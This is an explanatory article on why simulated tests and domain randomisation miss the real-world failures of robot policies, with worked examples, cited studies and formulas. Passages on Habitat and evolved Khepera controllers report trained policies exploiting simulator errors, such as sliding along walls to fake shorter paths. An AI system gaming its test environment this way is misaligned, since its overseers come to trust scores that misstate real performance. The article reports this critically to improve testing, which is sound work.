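# How simulated red teaming and synthetic data misrepresent the failures of robots and self-driving cars

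## What does it mean for a simulated test to miss a robot's failure?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts through a physical body, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a self-driving car. Engineers increasingly test these systems, and partly train them, in simulation before using them in the real world. A simulated test misses a failure when the robot completes its task in simulation but fails at it under the same conditions in reality. The opposite error also happens, when the robot fails in simulation but succeeds in the real world. Developers find this second kind of error fairly easily because a simulated failure gives them something to check, while a pass gives them no reason to look further.

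Suppose a robot arm in a kitchen is told to move the dishes from the table to a drying rack. Its policy is the learned program that turns sensor data and any instruction into actions. The policy moves the arm and gripper based on camera images, then receives new images of the changed scene. A rollout is one complete run of the policy on the task. A test condition is one particular arrangement, such as a certain mug in a certain spot under a certain light. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) describes robots moving from factory lines into homes, offices and shops, and argues that showing a robot can do a task is not enough there, because the situations vary endlessly and small errors compound.

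Two kinds of program can stand in for the kitchen. A physics simulator computes motion, contact and sensor readings from written equations and 3D models. Someone enters the mug's shape, mass and friction, and the program calculates what happens when the gripper closes. A world model uses patterns learned from recorded data to predict, usually as video, what the robot would observe after given actions, without anyone entering the mug's friction. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) describes a loop in which the world model predicts the next frames from the policy's actions, and the policy uses those frames to choose its next actions. Training or test data generated by either kind of program, rather than recorded in the real world, is called synthetic data.

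Simulated red teaming is a search, inside a simulator or world model, for conditions in which a policy fails or acts unsafely. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the military and computer security, where a red team plays the opponent so that the defenders can find their own weak points. For the dish robot, a red team might swap in a mug with an awkward handle, leave a knife among the plates or put a child's hand near the rack. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) automates the search for awkward shapes by making small changes to an object's shape in simulation until the policy fails. The researchers then tried the resulting shapes on real hardware with a grasping policy and an insertion policy.

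### Why real trials are scarce

Running the dish task a thousand times in a real kitchen is slow, because one arm can do only one run at a time, and after every run somebody has to put the dishes back in the right places and write down what happened. Most research studies therefore report success rates from about 20 to 40 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets a strict limit of 100.

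Robot tests are hard to run without people. *ScaleEvals* (2026) compares five general-purpose policies through continuous play, without a reset between trials, but it still needs acrylic barriers to keep the objects within the robot's reach and an automatic message that calls an operator when an arm has hardware trouble.

Some real-world tests also endanger the robot or the people near it. For example, it would be irresponsible to use a real child to test whether a robot arm will close on a child's hand. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) gives this danger as a reason to do large-scale testing in generated video and keep hardware tests small and careful. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) add that only a simulated experiment can be repeated exactly.

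*GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes real testing as the most trustworthy evidence, but real tests are still slow and expensive. According to *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of robot software testing, developers usually compromise by using simulation during development and real trials for validation. They still have to decide which conditions to test in the few real trials.

### Four outcomes and two rates

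Suppose the dish robot's developers write down 1,000 conditions, and suppose the real robot would fail in 40 of them (a number that nobody would know in practice). In simulation the policy fails in 50 conditions, and 30 of those are among the real 40. Every condition then falls into one of four cells:

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | 30 (confirmed failures) | 20 (spurious failures) | 50 |
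| **Passes in simulation** | 10 (missed failures) | 940 (agreed passes) | 950 |
| **Total** | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

A missed failure is a condition in which the policy passes in simulation but fails in reality. A spurious failure is one in which it fails in simulation but passes in reality. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), a report from a research workshop, traces both in part to differences between simulated and real worlds. It notes that faults appear in the field even after extensive simulation, and that faults found in simulation can prove unlikely in the field.

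Two rates summarise the table. Precision is the share of simulated failures that are real, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The miss rate is the share of real failures that simulation misses, here 10 of 40, or 25%. Many papers instead report recall, which is 100% minus the miss rate. Both precision and recall depend on which outcome a paper counts as positive. *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026), a video world model for robot arms, counts successes as positive, so its recall is the share of real successes that the simulator reproduces. A high recall there doesn't show that the simulator misses few failures.

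Suppose the developers retest all 50 simulated failures in the lab. Thirty recur, so the developers report a precision of 60%. That figure is correct and useful, but it comes entirely from the top row of the table. If there had been 100 missed failures in the bottom row, the retest would still have given 60%, while the miss rate would have been 77%. If the developers repaired the simulator until all 20 spurious failures disappeared, precision would rise to 100% and the miss rate would stay at 25%.

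To learn the miss rate they have to run real trials in conditions that the policy passed, and there the failures are thin on the ground: 10 among 950. If the developers pick 20 of those conditions at random and retest them, the chance of finding none of the missed failures is

$$\binom{940}{20} \Big/ \binom{950}{20} \approx 0.81.$$

The developers would therefore see 20 clean runs about four times in five. That result would be weak evidence that the simulator misses nothing, because even with 130 missed failures among the 950 passes, 20 clean runs would still occur about once in twenty attempts. For a 95% chance of catching at least one of the actual 10, the developers would need about 245 real trials, roughly six times the top of the range that Badithela and colleagues give as typical. They would also have to choose the conditions at random, as in Badithela and colleagues' method, because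 retesting only the most convenient passes would tell them nothing about the other conditions.

### What teams find when they retest the passes

Much of the favourable evidence about simulated red teaming concerns precision, or whether the failures it finds are real. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), eight engineers used a search tool called Surrealist to generate difficult simulated scenes for mobile robots. All eight rated it effective or very effective at exposing unknown failures, and participants said that the failures matched those they had seen on real robots. One engineer said the tool had already shown every failure they could recall. This bears on missed failures, but it is one person's memory and does not replace retesting the scenes that the robots passed. Another participant still wanted to retest in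 the real world.

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, retested simulated passes on a real robot, a small wheeled rover that uses a camera to follow a taped track. They searched for patches of image noise that would send the rover off the track, and generated 600 for the physics simulator Gazebo. They then tested 60 of these on the real rover, 30 that had caused a failure in simulation and 30 that had not. Each run needed manual setup and a reset, and after every recharge or reconnection the rover had to complete two normal laps before testing could continue.

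Each patch had one real run and two simulated ones, which gives 120 comparisons. The rover failed in both settings in 58 of them, passed in both in 31, failed only in simulation in 3 (spurious failures), and failed only in the real run in 28 (missed failures). Precision was therefore 95% and the miss rate 33%. A team that retested only the simulated failures would have measured the precision but not the miss rate, so it would have had good reason to trust its simulator.

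The real rover failed under 43 of the 60 patches, so an alarm raised at random would have been right 72% of the time. The miss rate also depends on the even split between simulated failures and simulated passes. In a typical archive from the search, about 70% of the patches caused failures in simulation, and reweighting the counts to that mix would lower the miss rate to roughly 18%. The simulated track was a large oval and the real one was a U shape with tighter turns, so the track, rather than the simulator's physics or camera, probably explains some of the 28 misses. Still, 28 of the 59 simulated passes ended with the real rover off the track, which is too many to treat a pass in that simulator as a sign of safety.

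Other setups produce the two errors in different proportions. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested robot-arm policies in paired trials, running the same policy from matched starting conditions in simulation and in reality. Among the pairs with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 succeeded only in reality. Part of the explanation is that the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the robot knocked it out of place more easily. In *SimFoundry* (2026), by contrast, the simulator produced far too many failures on a task similar to the kitchen example. A general-purpose policy called π0 stacked dishware successfully in 100% of real trials but 34% of simulated ones. It seems a developer can't assume in advance which way a given simulator will err. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) shows how severe the misses can be. A predictor that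 relied on simulation alone discovered failures with an accuracy of 11% in one example and 36% in another, compared with 89% and 100% for a method that also learned from a few runs of the true system.

### Where the term "reality gap" comes from

Researchers have worried that simulated tests miss robots' failures for about as long as they have used such tests. In the early 1990s, researchers in evolutionary robotics began to develop robot controllers by artificial selection. In this method, a computer generates many candidate controllers, scores them on a task, and combines and mutates the best. Selection takes thousands of trials, so most of it had to happen in simulation. In 1992, the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail completely on real ones.

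Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested the warning in *Noise and the reality gap*, whose title is an early use of the phrase "reality gap". They built a simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across, from careful measurements of its motors and sensors. They used it to evolve controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and seeking a light, at three levels of simulated noise: none, the level measured on the real robot, and double that level. Five runs for each combination produced 30 controllers. They loaded these onto the real Khepera and scored, by their own judgement, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

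Simulated and real behaviour matched best at the measured noise level, with average scores of 8 out of 10 for obstacle avoidance and 7.8 for light seeking. Without noise the averages fell to 6.2 and 5.6, and with double noise to 6.8 and 5.4. The scores are subjective and the groups small. One controller from the noiseless simulation circled the room endlessly by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. No real robot turns exactly ninety degrees, and since this controller was blind on one side, the real Khepera ended up hitting things. A light-seeking controller from the double-noise simulation needed the extra noise to push its sensor readings over a threshold, and on the real robot it mostly jittered on the spot. In both cases, selection had found a strategy that worked only because the simulator was wrong, so the simulated test missed the failure.

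Jakobi and colleagues concluded that, in simple cases, a careful simulation can produce controllers that behave almost identically in reality. They expected the approach to become less feasible as robots interacted with their surroundings in more complex ways. They also found some inconclusive evidence that extra noise can compensate for a simulator's defects. Adding noise in this way clearly resembles today's domain randomisation, in which developers draw simulator settings such as friction, lighting or sensor noise at random.

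Thirty years later the survey by Aljalbout and colleagues treats the reality gap as a large collection of smaller gaps in dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design. It also separates two things that people often run together. The reality gap proper is the difference between the simulated and the real environment: how the mug moves when the gripper pushes it, and what the camera records. The performance gap is the difference in how well one policy does in each, and it corresponds to the more common term sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and how it behaves in reality. Writing J for the policy's expected score and π for the policy, the survey defines the performance gap as

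$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|.$$

The distinction is useful in practice because no simulator is perfect. On this account, a simulator doesn't have to be, since a policy that tolerates small differences can perform equally well in one that gets many details wrong.

However, an average success rate can hide missed failures. The dish robot succeeds in 95% of conditions in simulation and 96% in reality, but simulation and reality disagree about 30 individual conditions. With 10 fewer spurious failures, the two rates would match, and the simulation would still miss the same 10 real failures. *SC3-Eval* (2026), a video-based evaluator of robot policies, therefore applies a stricter standard. It checks whether a simulated run fails in the same way as the real one, whether by misreading the instruction, failing to lift the object or failing to place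 it. If the simulated arm drops the mug and the real arm carries it to the wrong rack, the table above counts a confirmed failure, and developers might work on the grip even though it didn't cause the real failure.

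## Which failures do physics simulators get wrong?

A physics simulator advances in short time steps. In each step, it calculates the forces on every object, finds which objects are touching, works out how hard they push on each other, and updates their speeds and positions. It also renders a camera image whenever the policy needs one. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines five benchmarks, four of which use steps of 2 or 4 milliseconds, so ten seconds of dish-stacking would take 2,500 to 5,000 steps. Every stage replaces some of the physics with an approximation that takes less compute, which can hide a real failure or produce one that wouldn't happen in reality.

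### From motor command to camera image

According to Aljalbout and colleagues, most simulators assume that a motor delivers the commanded torque, or turning force, instantly and in exact proportion to the command. A real motor takes time to respond. Its gears also have backlash, or slack between the teeth, so when a joint reverses, the motor turns briefly before the arm moves. The manufacturer's firmware adds filters and limits that outsiders usually can't inspect, and on a battery-powered robot, the available torque drops as the battery's voltage falls. The simulated dish robot can therefore stop its arm exactly at the rim of a mug, when the real arm would brake slightly late and knock the mug over.

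Most simulators also treat every object as perfectly rigid. This matters little for a plate, but a rigid dishcloth can't fold around a finger or snag on the rack, and a mug has no leftover water to spill unless someone adds a model of liquid. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) simulates a plush toy and a rope as dense networks of small masses joined by springs, and adjusts the springs until the simulated motion matches a video of a person handling the object. It reports a strong correlation between simulated and real success rates, and a much weaker one for the standard simulator IsaacLab on rope routing and block pushing. Its tasks include no loose cloth or liquid.

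To find contacts quickly, the program replaces each detailed 3D model with a few simple shapes and checks these for overlap once per step. If one solid shape covers the whole handle of a mug, it fills the hole, and a finger that would fit through the real handle collides with it, causing a spurious failure. A simplified rack can cause the opposite error by leaving out a rough edge, so that the plate slides into its slot in simulation but jams in the real kitchen.

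The next stage, calculating the contact forces, is where simulators differ most. In Drake, one of three simulators compared by Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, a contact behaves like a stiff, damped spring. If two objects overlap by a depth δ, and the overlap grows at a rate δ̇, the force pushing them apart is

$$f_n = k\,(1 + b\,\dot{\delta})_+\,\delta_+ .$$

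Here k is the stiffness, b sets how much energy the impact absorbs, and the plus signs turn negative values into zero, so a contact can push but not pull. MuJoCo starts from rigid contact and softens it to make the calculation fast and stable. Heavy softening can make objects creep when they should stick, so a firmly gripped mug might slowly slide out of the simulated hand. Bullet keeps contacts rigid, but its solver may stop before it reaches an accurate answer. Simulators also tend to apply contact forces at single points. A real fingertip presses over a small patch and resists twisting, which a single point can't do, so a simulated mug may swing in a grip that would hold a real one steady.

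The program then turns the forces into new speeds and positions. Each update contains a small numerical error, and these errors can build up over a long task. Shorter steps reduce the errors but take more computing time. Acosta and colleagues found that shortening the steps below about 0.7 milliseconds did not further improve any simulator's predictions for a tossed cube, so the remaining errors had another cause, probably the contact models.

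Simulators can also misrepresent what a robot's cameras see. Simple renderers leave out lens flare and the distortion that a moving camera produces, and simulated depth cameras usually return clean distances where real ones have missing readings. A policy that finds the edge of a drinking glass in simulation might therefore miss it on a real table.

### How small errors compound

Small errors matter because the policy chooses each action from an observation that its previous action helped to produce. Suppose that the real mug turns slightly further than the simulated one when a finger first touches it. The next real image then differs from the next simulated image, the policy issues a different command, and the two runs separate further. A rough model of the separation e after each action t is

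$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + d,$$

where d is the new error that the simulator adds and a describes how the policy's response enlarges or shrinks the existing one. Let d be 1 millimetre. If a is 1.1, the two runs are about 16 centimetres apart after 30 actions. If a is 0.8, because the policy looks at the mug and corrects its aim, they never get more than 5 millimetres apart. The same simulator could be accurate enough for the second policy and useless for the first.

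The developers of PyRobot, a software library for robots, used motion capture to measure how far a small wheeled robot's movements deviate from its commands. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) simulated the same list of commands many times, with random errors based on those measurements. With nothing to correct the errors, the robot ended up in widely different places.

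Contact can also make two nearly identical runs diverge suddenly. When a mug lands near the edge of the rack, a difference too small to see can determine whether it stays or falls.

### Simulated impacts compared with real ones

Acosta and colleagues compared simulators with recordings of 550 tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They started each simulated toss from the real cube's measured position and speed, and tuned each simulator's stiffness, damping and friction to match the recorded trajectories as closely as possible. The errors below are therefore close to the lowest possible for each simulator.

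| Simulator | Average position error (share of cube width) | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 0.36 |

These are good results for an object that tumbles and slides, and the researchers call the agreement surprisingly good. But they measured the real friction by tilting the table and got 0.18, which matches none of the best-fitting values. The friction setting seems to compensate for other faults in each contact model. A developer who carefully measures a mug's friction and enters that value may therefore not get the most accurate simulation.

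The average also hides some tosses that ended differently in simulation than in reality. Drake and Bullet produced less bounce than the real cube showed. This usually made little difference, but occasionally the simulated cube came to rest on a different face because it slid where the real one bounced. An error like this matters for a robot that has to set a mug upright, because the task fails if the mug ends up on its side.

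The researchers also tested Drake and MuJoCo on 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. They fed the motor torques recorded on the real robot into the simulators and compared the motion for 50 milliseconds around landing. Both simulators reproduced the vertical motion well, but when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, they made it twist more than it really did, probably because of the single-point contacts. The researchers conclude that simulators can be suitable for designing and checking controllers in tasks with hard impacts. The evidence supports that for the moment of landing, but 50 milliseconds is too short to show whether the robot would stay upright.

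Impacts are harder to measure when a robot is being controlled throughout, as in most manipulation. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) explains that vibration and slightly staggered contacts make the motion just after an impact different at every repetition, and that the controller is already changing the robot's speeds by then. Comparing measured speeds directly with simulated ones would therefore mislead. The paper's method gives the controller the simulator's prediction of the speeds after impact and measures how much the controller has to correct the motion. If the prediction is right, very little correction should be needed.

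### A can thrown out of its basket

Zhou and colleagues found a contact error that had determined results on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. In one task, the robot has to put a can in a basket. A policy called LingBot-VA placed the can correctly and let go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a spurious failure, since a real can doesn't leave a basket that way.

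The researchers traced the error to PhysX, RoboTwin's physics engine. When PhysX calculates the distance between two shapes, it treats any triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres as a line. Pieces of a thin basket wall can fall below that limit. The engine then calculates that the can and the wall overlap by about 2 centimetres, when they are typically 1.5 centimetres apart. It removes this false overlap in a single 4-millisecond step, which requires moving an object at about 5 metres per second.

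Forty of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on five tasks with thin-walled containers contained an event of this kind. To find out how many it had caused, the researchers replayed the exact motor commands but limited how fast the engine could push the object away. This turned 21 of the 40 failures into successes. Another 19 runs contained such an event but succeeded, in some cases because the can flew up and landed back in the basket, and 10 of those became failures. The correction therefore changed the outcome of 31 runs but raised the success rate only from 83.1% to 87.3%. In a replay the policy can't react to an object that now stays put, so the researchers also repaired the engine and ran new tests. LingBot-VA then succeeded in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 89 before the repair.

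The fault also affected which conditions the benchmark tested. RoboTwin drops any starting scene in which its own scripted demonstration fails. It had dropped 22 scenes from the can task, but the demonstration succeeded in 13 of them once the researchers limited the speed of separation.

The damage was fairly limited. On 39 other RoboTwin tasks, the repair barely changed LingBot-VA's score, which went from 721 successes in 780 runs to 719. Two benchmarks that use MuJoCo had only 7 such events in 700 runs, all of them slow. MuJoCo removes an overlap gradually, over many steps. This softness made it the least accurate simulator for the tossed cube, but it probably helps here. In LIBERO, one of the MuJoCo benchmarks, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting scenes had objects partly embedded in the floor or table. This hardly affected the scores, because the objects popped out and settled before the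 policy began to act.

Simulator faults changed the ranking of policies on one benchmark but not on another. RoboTwin ranked a policy called HyVLA first of five with the faulty engine, but with the repaired engine its ranking of all five matched tests on a real robot. On RoboDojo, correcting for these events did not change the rank of any of the eight policies.

### Robots that slid along walls

Some simulator errors help the robot, and training tends to produce behavior that exploits them. These errors are harder to notice than a can flying out of a basket. In the Khepera experiments of 1995, evolution produced a controller that depended on exact ninety-degree turns. Kadian and colleagues found a modern case in Habitat, a simulator in which virtual robots learn to find their way through scanned buildings.

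When a simulated robot in Habitat drove into a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. Many simulators and game engines work this way because it makes steering smoother for human players. Some policies trained in Habitat by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score, learned to take shortcuts by driving into obstacles and sliding around them. Habitat measured distance as a straight line between the start and end of each move, so the recorded path could pass through the wall and be shorter than any path open to a real robot. The real robot had a bump sensor that stopped its wheels at first contact.

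To measure the effect, the researchers scanned a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles and loaded the scan into Habitat. They tested nine policies in the real room and its copy, using three layouts and the same starting points and goals. This took 810 runs, half of them in the real room, and 40.5 hours of robot time. Under the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public competition, almost every policy succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but success rates in the real room varied widely.

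The researchers summarised the match with the Pearson correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. They also used SPL, which scores successful runs higher when their paths are shorter.

| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order by SPL (of 36) | 9 | 5 |

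One policy trained with sliding on had an SPL of 0.80 in the simulator under the competition settings and 0.61 on the robot. With sliding off, it scored 0.64 in the simulator. The researchers also tried adding motor noise to the simulator, but its results matched the robot's best without any. The competition settings had no motor noise either, so the whole improvement came from turning sliding off. However, the researchers chose this setting using the same nine policies and real runs that produced the table, so it might predict less well for new policies.

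*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a similar contrast in robot manipulation. It compared simulated and real results on four tasks with a robot arm and a three-fingered robot. Simulated scores from CortexBench, an existing benchmark, had a correlation of -0.475 with real scores, so higher simulated scores tended to go with lower real ones. The correlation was 0.895 for simulations that closely mirrored the real set-up.

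### Why the best simulated score is usually too high

When developers choose the policy with the highest simulated score, that score tends to overstate real performance even if the simulator has no systematic flaw, because the choice favours policies that the simulator happens to overrate. Suppose the dish robot's developers compare ten ways of gripping a mug, each of which would really succeed 80% of the time. For each grip, the simulator is equally likely to give a score ten points too high or ten points too low, so on average it is right. The developers pick the grip with the highest score. Unless the simulator underrates all ten, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance, that grip scores 90% in simulation but succeeds 80% of the time in the kitchen.

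Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this simulation optimisation bias. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers inside a policy and ξ for the physical properties of one possible world, such as its masses and friction. J(θ, ξ) is the policy's expected score in that world. The developers draw n simulated worlds at random and choose the policy with the highest average score across them, written Ĵₙ(θ). The bias is

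$$b = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\!\left[\max_{\theta} \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] - \max_{\theta} \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\!\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right] \;\ge\; 0.$$

The first term is the score developers can expect to see after fitting the policy to the worlds they happened to draw. The second is the best average that any single policy could achieve over all possible worlds. The first can't be smaller, because choosing a new policy for every draw works at least as well on those draws as using one policy for all of them. In the mug example the bias is almost exactly ten percentage points. It tends to shrink as developers draw more worlds.

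Muratore and colleagues tested simulation-trained policies on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Policies trained on a single simulated model solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial. Most of the policies trained on randomly varied models worked on the real machines.

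The inequality covers chance errors when the real world falls within the range of simulated ones. Wall-sliding was a different kind of error because every simulated building allowed it, so training in more buildings wouldn't have removed it. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, credits Koos and colleagues with suggesting in 2010 that the policies that perform best in a simulator often depend on whatever it simulates badly. If that's right, developers should be most careful with the policies that score highest. Searching for failures in the same simulator won't expose the problem, because the simulator still has the error that raised the scores.

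### When "pick up" always works

Some tests don't simulate physical contact at all. A household safety benchmark, for example, may check whether a robot's plan is sensible, such as whether it leaves a knife within a child's reach. The simplest way to build such a test is to treat "pick up the knife" as a single command that puts the knife in the robot's hand. The test can reveal a dangerous plan, but it can't show the robot dropping the knife, because the benchmark doesn't simulate drops.

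The omission matters more as plans get longer. Suppose that a plan includes ten pick-ups and that the real gripper holds on 98% of the time. The chance that it drops at least one object is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18.$$

In a benchmark where every pick-up succeeds, the same plan would have no chance of a drop. If the objects are knives and glasses, the physical risk could easily be larger than the risk from bad planning.

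Simulators that do model contact sometimes take a similar shortcut by fixing a soft object to the gripper, which Zhang and colleagues describe as common but unrealistic. In their simulator, only friction holds the object, and the fingers stop closing when the contact force reaches a set limit, so the object can slip if the grip is poor.

Objects can also stick by accident. In RoboLab, another benchmark that uses PhysX, Zhou and colleagues looked for objects that kept moving with the fingers after the gripper opened. Their software flagged 179 of 4,800 runs. They checked 20 of these by eye and confirmed that in 10 the object was stuck to the gripper or passing through it. They also point out that SafeVLA-Bench, which looks for successful runs that break a safety rule, takes the simulated physics as correct. Any contact errors in the simulator would carry over into the results of a safety check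 of this kind.

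## Why does domain randomisation miss sensor drift and wear?

A developer can't measure the friction of every mug and the exact angle of every camera. Domain randomisation instead draws such values at random in the simulator, so that a policy has to cope with many slightly different worlds. This works fairly well for quantities that are unknown but fixed, but less well for sensor drift, a slow change in a sensor's error over hours or months. Most simulators draw new values for every run, whereas a real camera that slips by 3 millimetres stays out of place from one run to the next.

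### How it works

As in the previous section, J(θ, ξ) is the expected score of a policy with adjustable numbers θ in a simulated world with properties ξ, such as a certain friction and camera angle. The developers choose a distribution ν for those properties, often just a range in which every value is equally likely. The policy's score under domain randomisation is the average over that distribution:

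$$\bar{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \nu}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right].$$

Training adjusts θ to maximise this average. In a test, the developers keep θ fixed and report the average. If each run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is the success rate.

Each randomly drawn value usually stays fixed for one whole run, or episode. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), which presents a drone simulator, calls this the standard recipe. It recommends varying each motor by up to 5% and delaying commands by up to 50 milliseconds, and keeping both values constant until the flight ends. Noise in the position reading, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, changes at every time step.

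Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to camera images in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They covered simulated objects with random, unrealistic textures, reasoning that with enough variety the real world might look like another variation. A detector trained only on these images located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres.

Developers originally picked the randomisation ranges by judgement. Aljalbout and colleagues describe two more systematic approaches. Akkaya and colleagues widen the ranges automatically as the policy succeeds. Tiboni and colleagues, like Chebotar and colleagues, choose them using data from the real robot. Ranges fitted to data describe the robot on the day the data was recorded, and may no longer fit it after a year in a kitchen.

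### Evidence and theory

Randomisation often helps, including on the real balancing machines that Muratore and colleagues used. *GzDRL* (2026) trained one simulated drone to balance a pole with fixed mass, inertia and motor response, and another with values that varied by up to 10%. Across 1,000 simulated flights with varied values, the first averaged 440 points and the second 643. This is the easiest kind of test, because the second drone had trained on the same variation.

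Good results in randomised simulation don't always carry over to hardware. *Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared several randomisation strategies and found that the real robot's performance differed substantially from simulation for all but one.

Theoretical work suggests that successful domain randomisation depends on two things. First, the randomised ranges must include real conditions. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) assumes that the real world matches one of the possible simulated worlds. Second, *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) emphasises that the policy needs memory, because it often has to infer from past observations which world it is in.

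A small example shows why memory matters. A motor has to bring a joint to zero from a position x, but the developers don't know which way round someone wired it. A command u moves the joint by bu, where b is either 1 or -1. If the policy always sends u = -kx, the next position is

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - bk)\,x_t.$$

The joint settles at zero only if k is between 0 and 2 when b is 1, and between -2 and 0 when b is -1, so no single k works for both. A policy with memory can push once, see which way the joint moves, and choose the right sign. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes collections of systems in which a controller that uses recent history can stabilise every member, but no fixed linear controller without memory can.

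### Errors that nobody included

A policy may fail when it meets a value outside its training range. *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame* (Chang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to insert pegs when its estimate of the hole's position was slightly wrong. The errors in training had standard deviations of up to 5 millimetres along each axis. In simulation, the policy succeeded in 97% of runs at 5 millimetres, 89% at 10 and 56% at 20. Training on a wider range can help with such errors, provided the policy can still learn the task.

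Domain randomisation can't help with an effect that has no setting in the simulator. Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, trained a humanoid robot to perform a Japanese festival dance. The simulator varied the floor's friction and bounciness but not its softness, and the robot fell on foam flooring with every version of the policy. Shehata suggests varying softness too, but hadn't tried it. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear and heat among the effects that simulators commonly leave out.

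*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how narrow the benefit of randomisation can be. The benchmark leaves a set of simulated tasks unchanged and alters the robot's hardware. Cui, Wang and colleagues compared two policies of the same design, one of which had extra training on varied scenes, including varied positions of the main camera. When the main camera was moved, that training raised the success rate from 59% to 79%, averaged over all five levels of severity. But the two policies scored within 2 percentage points of each other when the arm was miscalibrated or when the wrist camera, which the training hadn't varied, was moved.

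Randomisation can also cause failures. Shehata found that the training software sometimes wrote wrong settings into the file that controls the real robot, making it tremble and fall without any error message. He attributes this to randomised training values leaking into the file. The policy was excellent in simulation, so simulated tests could not have revealed the fault.

### Noise averages out, but an offset stays

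Random noise is the easiest sensor error to tolerate. If each position reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, the average of 100 readings is typically off by about 5/√100, or 0.5 millimetres. Averaging does not reduce a constant offset of 5 millimetres.

The dancing humanoid shows the difference on hardware. It estimates its own position from its sensors, and that estimate drifts. An early policy, trained with noise that changed at every step, relied on the estimate and made the robot correct errors that didn't exist. The robot finished the dance only on a foam mat with someone steadying it by hand. Shehata then added lasting errors to the simulated estimate, and with the next version the robot danced unaided on a hard floor for 22 seconds. The trials used different floors, so they don't cleanly measure the effect. The second version had a lower simulated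 score than the first, 35.4 against 40.3, because its simulation was harder, so choosing by score would have selected the version that did worse on the robot.

Later versions trained in 10-second episodes without the lasting errors, and almost all of them ended without a failure. The final routine ran for 9.7 minutes on the real humanoid, which stayed on its feet but ended about 1.5 metres behind its starting point. A 10-second test is too short to show an error of that size building up.

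Even when an offset lasts for a whole episode, averaging over many random draws can hide the failures that a particular offset causes. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) added an offset to all seven components of a simulated robot's motion commands. The policy succeeded 42% of the time when each component's offset was drawn at random between -0.1 and 0.1 for every episode, and 9% of the time when all seven offsets were set to 0.1. A robot with a fault like that would have it in every run, but random draws would almost never reproduce it, because all seven offsets would exceed 0.08 in only about one in ten million episodes.

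### One fault can affect several readings

Domain randomisation usually draws each value independently, but a single physical fault often affects several parts of the system. An error in a joint encoder, the sensor that measures a joint's angle, affects both the hand position that the policy receives and the estimate that the arm's controller uses. When Cui and colleagues added noise to the policy's input, average success barely changed, from 93.2% to 93.1%. When they added the same noise to the controller's estimate, one policy's success fell from 96% to 47% at a noise level of 2 centimetres. A test that varies only the policy's input would therefore make a serious encoder fault look harmless.

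Chang and colleagues analyse a similar link. Their robot uses an estimated position p̂ for the hole, which differs from the true position p* by an error ε. The policy sees p̂, and its commands are also relative to p̂. A command to move to a displacement Δ from the hole therefore sends the arm to

$$\hat{p} + \Delta = p^{*} + \varepsilon + \Delta.$$

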